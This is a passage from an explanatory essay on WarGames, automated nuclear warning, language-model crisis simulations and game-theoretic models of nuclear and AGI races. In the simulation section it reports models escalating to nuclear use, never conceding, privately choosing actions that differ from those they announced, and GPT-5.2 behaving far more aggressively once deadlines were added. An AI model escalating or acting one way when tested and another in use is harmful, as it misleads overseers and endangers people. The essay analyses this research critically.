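This is the most persuasive argument for automation. Another is that a computer that assessed a warning faster would leave the president more time to think. Supporters can also point out that people make mistakes, one of which may have caused the 1979 alarm. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that attack times had become so short that the United States might need an automated response system of its own.

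Faster analysis would be useful, but a faster launch would not have helped in any of the cases above, because the alarms ended when people took time to check them. The United States can also retaliate from submarines after losing its silos, which weakens the case for deciding in minutes. Automation moves much of the human error to the people who write, test and maintain the software, and their mistakes are harder to correct once a machine has acted on them.

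Modern AI adds a further difficulty. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is correct. In June 1980 the random 2s looked like nonsense, which helped officers dismiss them, but a modern system's errors could be much more plausible.

### Language models as national leaders

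Researchers have recently run simulations similar to WOPR's, in which language models play out international crises. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run fictional countries and found that all of them tended to escalate conflicts, occasionally to the use of nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intended action. They then privately and simultaneously chose their actual actions, which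 could differ from those they had announced, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out war was much rarer. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least the level shown.

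| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing total war, which contradicts his main text.

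No model ever surrendered or made even a minimal concession, although eight of the options allowed it. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices. After a nuclear action, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the games had a deadline. It was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won three-quarters of those. This is probably the most useful result, because someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it safe. Payne acknowledges, though, that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

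Payne's models never conceded, but the game gave them little reason to, so their behaviour is less informative than it looks. Every game produced a winner, and two ended at the deadline with a decisive nuclear strike. WOPR gives up because all its simulations end without a winner, a conclusion that Payne's rules hardly allowed his models to reach. Some of the instructions also encouraged risk, for example by telling a leader that "this opportunity may not come again". Training may also have made the models less likely to concede, as Payne suggests.

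Payne had no human players either. He contrasts the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but people may also be more reckless in a game than in a real crisis. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues offers a fairer comparison because it gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

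Even a perfect game would be weak evidence about a deployed system. A military system would have different instructions, data and limits, and probably a person checking its advice. The model might also behave differently if it treated the situation as real, and GPT-5.2's behavior shows how much a change of setting can matter. Officers stopped the real false alarms by checking independent radar and making phone calls, but Payne's models could do neither. His results are a good reason not to assume that a model that is polite in conversation will be restrained in a crisis, but they are not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

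### Human control and two readings of the film

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, though defence ministries are exploring AI for intelligence analysis and crisis planning. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, provided no way to check compliance, and did not include Russia.

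The Lima statement also covered only the decision itself. In the real false alarms, machines gave bad information to the people who would have had to decide. A president could meet the statement's terms while relying entirely on a computer's report of an attack. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That wording better fits what went wrong in 1979 and 1980.

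Two recent articles read *WarGames* as a warning about delegation. In *Which games not to play*, Crick (2026) argues that the military in the film treats hesitation as a fault without asking whether it contains useful judgement. He observes that WOPR is not malicious and works exactly as its designers intended, but can't adequately tell exploring a decision from having the authority to make one. Crick thinks the harder question is what people should never have delegated to it. This reading fits the film better than the common view that WOPR malfunctions. It also fits the American record, in which faulty computers did limited harm because they had no authority to launch.

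In *The 'War Games' problem*, Desai draws the more technical lesson that people who give an AI agent a goal must also control what it can do. WOPR's goal is to win, and it can also write to NORAD's screens and try launch codes. Either ability would be dangerous even if its designers had chosen a better goal. NORAD took a precaution of this kind after the false alarm of November 1979, when it spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that its engineers could simulate attacks using computers with no connection to the live warning system.

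## Does "not to play" follow, for nuclear weapons and for AI?

WOPR reasons from drawn games of tic-tac-toe to nuclear war and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play." We can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to test whether that conclusion follows. We can't use it to determine whether real governments are in the situation a game describes, and people who argue over applying the line to AI disagree mostly about that.

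### What a run of draws proves

Minimax solves tic-tac-toe by working backwards from finished boards. It scores a finished board 1 if X has won, -1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. Any earlier position is worth the highest score X can reach from it if it is X's turn, and the lowest score O can reach if it is O's turn, because O wants X to lose.

Suppose X opens in the centre. O can reply on an edge or in a corner, and by symmetry it doesn't matter which edge or which corner. If O takes the top edge, X takes the top left corner and threatens to complete the diagonal, so O has to block at the bottom right. X then takes the left edge, which threatens both the left column and the middle row. O can block only one, so the edge reply loses. If O replies in a corner, it can block every threat X makes, and the game is a draw. O therefore picks the corner, and the centre opening is worth 0. X's other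 openings are also worth 0, so two players who make no mistakes will always draw.

Either player can still win at tic-tac-toe. Of the 255,168 possible games, X wins 131,184, O wins 77,904 and 46,080 are draws. Two players who chose their squares at random would draw about one game in eight, so WOPR's long run of draws shows that it has learned to play both sides competently. It could win against a careless opponent.

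### From a drawn game to a ruinous war

Tic-tac-toe is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Two experts who draw every game are no worse off for playing. The game may be pointless, but nobody has a reason to refuse to play. Countries have a reason to refuse a nuclear war because it could ruin both sides. A zero-sum game can't represent that outcome, since one side's loss is always the other's gain.

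WOPR's simulations show that no war plan produces a winner, but that alone doesn't settle what to do. Suppose its designers had scored victory as 1 and everything else as 0. After running every plan, WOPR would have found no way to win, but peace and firing all its missiles would both score 0, so it would have no reason to choose peace. If its designers had told it to maximise the gap between American and Soviet survivors, it might even have found a plan that counted as a win. It stops only because it ranks mutual ruin below no war at all, and the film never explains where that ranking came from.

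Minimax could recommend a first strike. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives illustrative payoffs for two nuclear powers. If both hold fire, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it suffers retaliation and gets -2, while its victim gets -5. If both strike, each gets -4, because each has destroyed some of the other's missiles. The worst result of striking is -4 and the worst result of holding fire is -5, so a player following minimax would strike. Planning for the worst makes sense in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent gains from hurting you, but a nuclear enemy that attacks also brings retaliation on itself.

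In this game, each side does best to hold fire if it expects the other to hold fire, and to strike if it expects a strike. If both sides' missiles were certain to survive a first strike, neither side would gain by striking, whatever the other did. The film's line is sound advice about starting a war under that condition, and submarines came close to making missiles that safe.

### Not fighting and not arming

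WOPR decides not to launch its missiles, but it doesn't get rid of them. Refusing to fight a war is a different decision from refusing to arm for one, and the incentives can be opposite. In the same forum post's example, building nuclear weapons lowers a side's score by 1, and a side that has them alone can take 2 from the other. If only one side builds, it gets 1 and the other gets -2. If both build, each gets -1, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each side is better off building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

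A deterrence theorist can therefore accept the film's line as advice against fighting a nuclear war but reject it as advice against having nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit mutual assured destruction with a central role in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from total war. On this view, countries avoid nuclear war because each can see that the others are ready to fight one.

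Supporters of disarmament answer that readiness carries its own continuing risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in eighty years would be about 55%. If it were 0.5%, the chance of avoiding war for eighty years would be about two in three, so we can't tell from a long peace whether the annual risk is small or zero. Deterrence also does little about accidents like those of 1979 and 1980, since a threat can't discourage an attack that nobody intends.

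Deterrence theorists can reply that disarmament is also risky, because a country that secretly kept a few weapons would have great power over one that had fully disarmed. This is a strong objection to disarming alone, but a weaker one to disarming together under inspection, which is what most supporters of disarmament want. Neither side has proved its case. Deterrence gives leaders a good reason not to attack deliberately, but nobody knows how much risk of accidental war the world accepts in exchange.

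### A race between two sides

The same problem appears in any race towards something powerful and dangerous. In an invented example, winning is worth 10, losing is worth -10, a catastrophe for both sides is worth -100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the probability of catastrophe is *p*. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *q*.

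With *q* at 5%, a side racing alone has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, so its average result is 4.5. The table gives the average result for one side in three versions of the race.

| *p* | *q* | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain while the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.5 | 0 | -10 | -14.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
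| 15% | 10% | -1 | 0 | -15 | -19 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 10% | -1 | 0 | -20 | -19 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides race and expect -10, although they could have had 0. A promise to stop won't hold unless something such as inspections or penalties makes breaking it less attractive.

In the middle row, neither side wants to race alone, so an agreement would hold if each trusted the other to keep it, but without that trust they race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each hunt a rabbit instead if they expect the others not to help.

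Only the bottom row supports the film's line for a side acting alone. In that row, joining the race doubles the risk of catastrophe, and the added risk outweighs an even chance of winning. Restraint is therefore the best move available, but a side that restrains itself while its rival races still expects -19, which is hard to call winning.

Which row applies depends on two comparisons. Racing against a restrained rival is the better choice only while *q* is below about 9%. Staying out of a rival's race is better only if joining would add roughly nine or more percentage points to the risk. So even when the overall danger is very high, a side has no reason to stop alone if its own racing adds little to that danger.

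### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, applied the line to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies should gain a clear lead by developing AI quickly and restricting rivals' access to chips. Tegmark called this a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

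If he is right, a country that stops alone doesn't save anyone, because its rival can still build AGI. Tegmark proposes that each country allow AI it can control and forbid AGI until developers can show that it is safe. He expects governments to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. This depends on each government restraining itself first and negotiating afterwards, which is roughly the bottom row of the table.

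A reply under his post objected that the only winning move is "agreement", not "not to play". Its author was probably Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for a treaty on AI, since it recommends an "open intergovernmental constituent assembly", an unusual phrase also used in Guerreschi's (2024) *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*. The correction is right for the first two rows of the table, where restraint works only if both sides accept it. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has since moved in this direction. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a call to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, instead of relying on each developer to hold back.

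### "If we stop, they win"

The usual objection to a pause in AI development is that it would let a rival take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because a country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument about China, citing Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence.

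The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in the forum post, adds another difference from nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and not use it, but if AGI is as dangerous as its critics fear, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that has paused therefore can't retaliate once its rival succeeds. Ash concludes that racing makes sense unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

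The first point is good, but Ash's 50% figure is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe would be just as bad as winning would be good. Racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile at a 10% risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad, according to the post. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a side deciding whether to break a working agreement is comparing victory with peace.

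Fear of losing still matters, because it makes an agreement harder to trust. If losing were worth -100 in the table's bottom row, perhaps because it meant permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship, a side whose rival was racing would expect -56 from racing and -100 from restraint. It would no longer stop if its rival kept racing, though it would still keep an agreement it trusted. The value of winning is also disputable. One commenter under the post observed that a leader who expected AI to cure ageing might value winning very highly and so accept more risk.

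Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find similar possibilities in a more detailed model of two countries that each choose to pause or race. They assume that pausing is fully safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some cases both countries race, in some both pause, and in some each needs to trust the other. In another, the leader pauses because its position lets it be cautious, while the country behind races because it sees no other chance to catch up. In the model, pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

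The paper concedes that there is currently limited room for a moratorium. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on it, adds that present investment suggests the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. The model therefore shows that a pause can be in a country's interest, but not that one would work today. Both governments would also have to believe the risk was high. If one put *q* at 5%, it would want to break an agreement that the other was content to keep.

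### Does a worse catastrophe stop the race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however terrible, need not make everyone stop. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy AGI in a race that has already begun. If the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad for both players, whoever deploys first, it lowers the value of every option by the same amount and so doesn't affect their choice. Under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region", the players then deploy even when they expect a net loss from doing so.

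In the invented race, suppose the rival is already racing and the risk of catastrophe is 10% whether or not the other side joins. Joining is then worth -10 and staying out -19. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, joining is worth -100 and staying out -109. Joining is better by 9 in both cases, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice.

But the worse catastrophe makes a great difference when the rival is not racing. Racing alone at a 10% risk is then worth -91, compared with -1 in the original example. Tan's result is so bleak because he assumes the rival will accelerate, while Roussel and colleagues let both sides choose to pause. So they disagree largely about whether a government that slowed down could expect its rival to notice and respond. Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters won't end the race. That is plausible if each government stays sure the other will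 keep racing, but a disaster could change both governments' minds at once.

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for a general audience. It argues that mutual destruction prevented nuclear war because neither side could hope to win, whereas the first country with AGI might win everything, so deterrence would encourage a sprint to build it. This conclusion depends heavily on whether the first country really would win everything. A guest of 80,000 Hours said in an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence that if nuclear deterrence survives, there will still be significant limits on what a country can impose on a nuclear-armed rival. Coming second in the race to AGI would then be much less frightening.

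### Changing the game

If the incentives favour racing, one answer is to change them. Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage or making the winner share the prize. It is hard to see liability working between superpowers, since no court could make either of them pay. Sharing is more promising in theory. If winner and loser both ended up with 0 in the table's top row, racing while the rival held back would be worth -5, and restraint would become the best choice whatever the rival did. But it would be difficult to convince a country that a victorious rival would share.

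Inspection discourages cheating by lowering the cheater's chance of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of an agreement at 1 and that of catastrophe at 0. Suppose victory is worth 2, defeat 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If a cheater can go undetected long enough to have a 90% chance of winning, cheating has an expected value of 1.62, so the cheater will break the agreement. If inspectors discover the violation quickly, the chance of winning falls towards 50% and cheating is worth about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 from complying.

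In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as they call it, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. This partly answers the Lowy Institute article, because the threat applies before anyone has won. It is also the deterrence reading of the film's line, in which states don't try for a monopoly because their rivals are ready to sabotage the attempt.

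However, a missile launch is much easier to identify than a dangerous training run. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and signalling intentions among the hard problems. A government that misread a rival's data centre could attack it by mistake, and the rival would have to decide how to respond. A threat of sabotage also keeps the peace only if it rarely has to be carried out. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a one-round game and finds that both end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

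In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for AI arms control and a new détente, like the easing of tension that the superpowers pursued in the 1970s. The Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up, but he thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. He also fears that China might act first, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. He supports this judgement about Chinese leaders' thinking more with historical parallels than with direct evidence. But even a modest chance of such a move, which the table leaves out, would lower the value of racing.

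*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who seems to assume that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It adds that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Winning the race might therefore be worth less than its supporters suppose, even if the AI stays under control.

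American policy has so far leaned towards keeping the lead in AI. Donald Trump postponed an order on voluntary AI oversight in May 2026, and Ferguson quotes him explaining that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Anthropic argued the same month for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Some people inside the companies are much less comfortable with racing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. That is a personal estimate of the total risk, so it can't simply be entered as *q* in the table. According to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis, who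 runs Google DeepMind, has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, a position that fits the middle row.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, the only test so far of a one-sided halt, and a small one. The company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treats this as a sign that governments should control dangerous uses instead of trying to stop AI. The episode illustrates how little one company's halt achieves while its rivals carry on, but it is poor evidence about a halt that included them.
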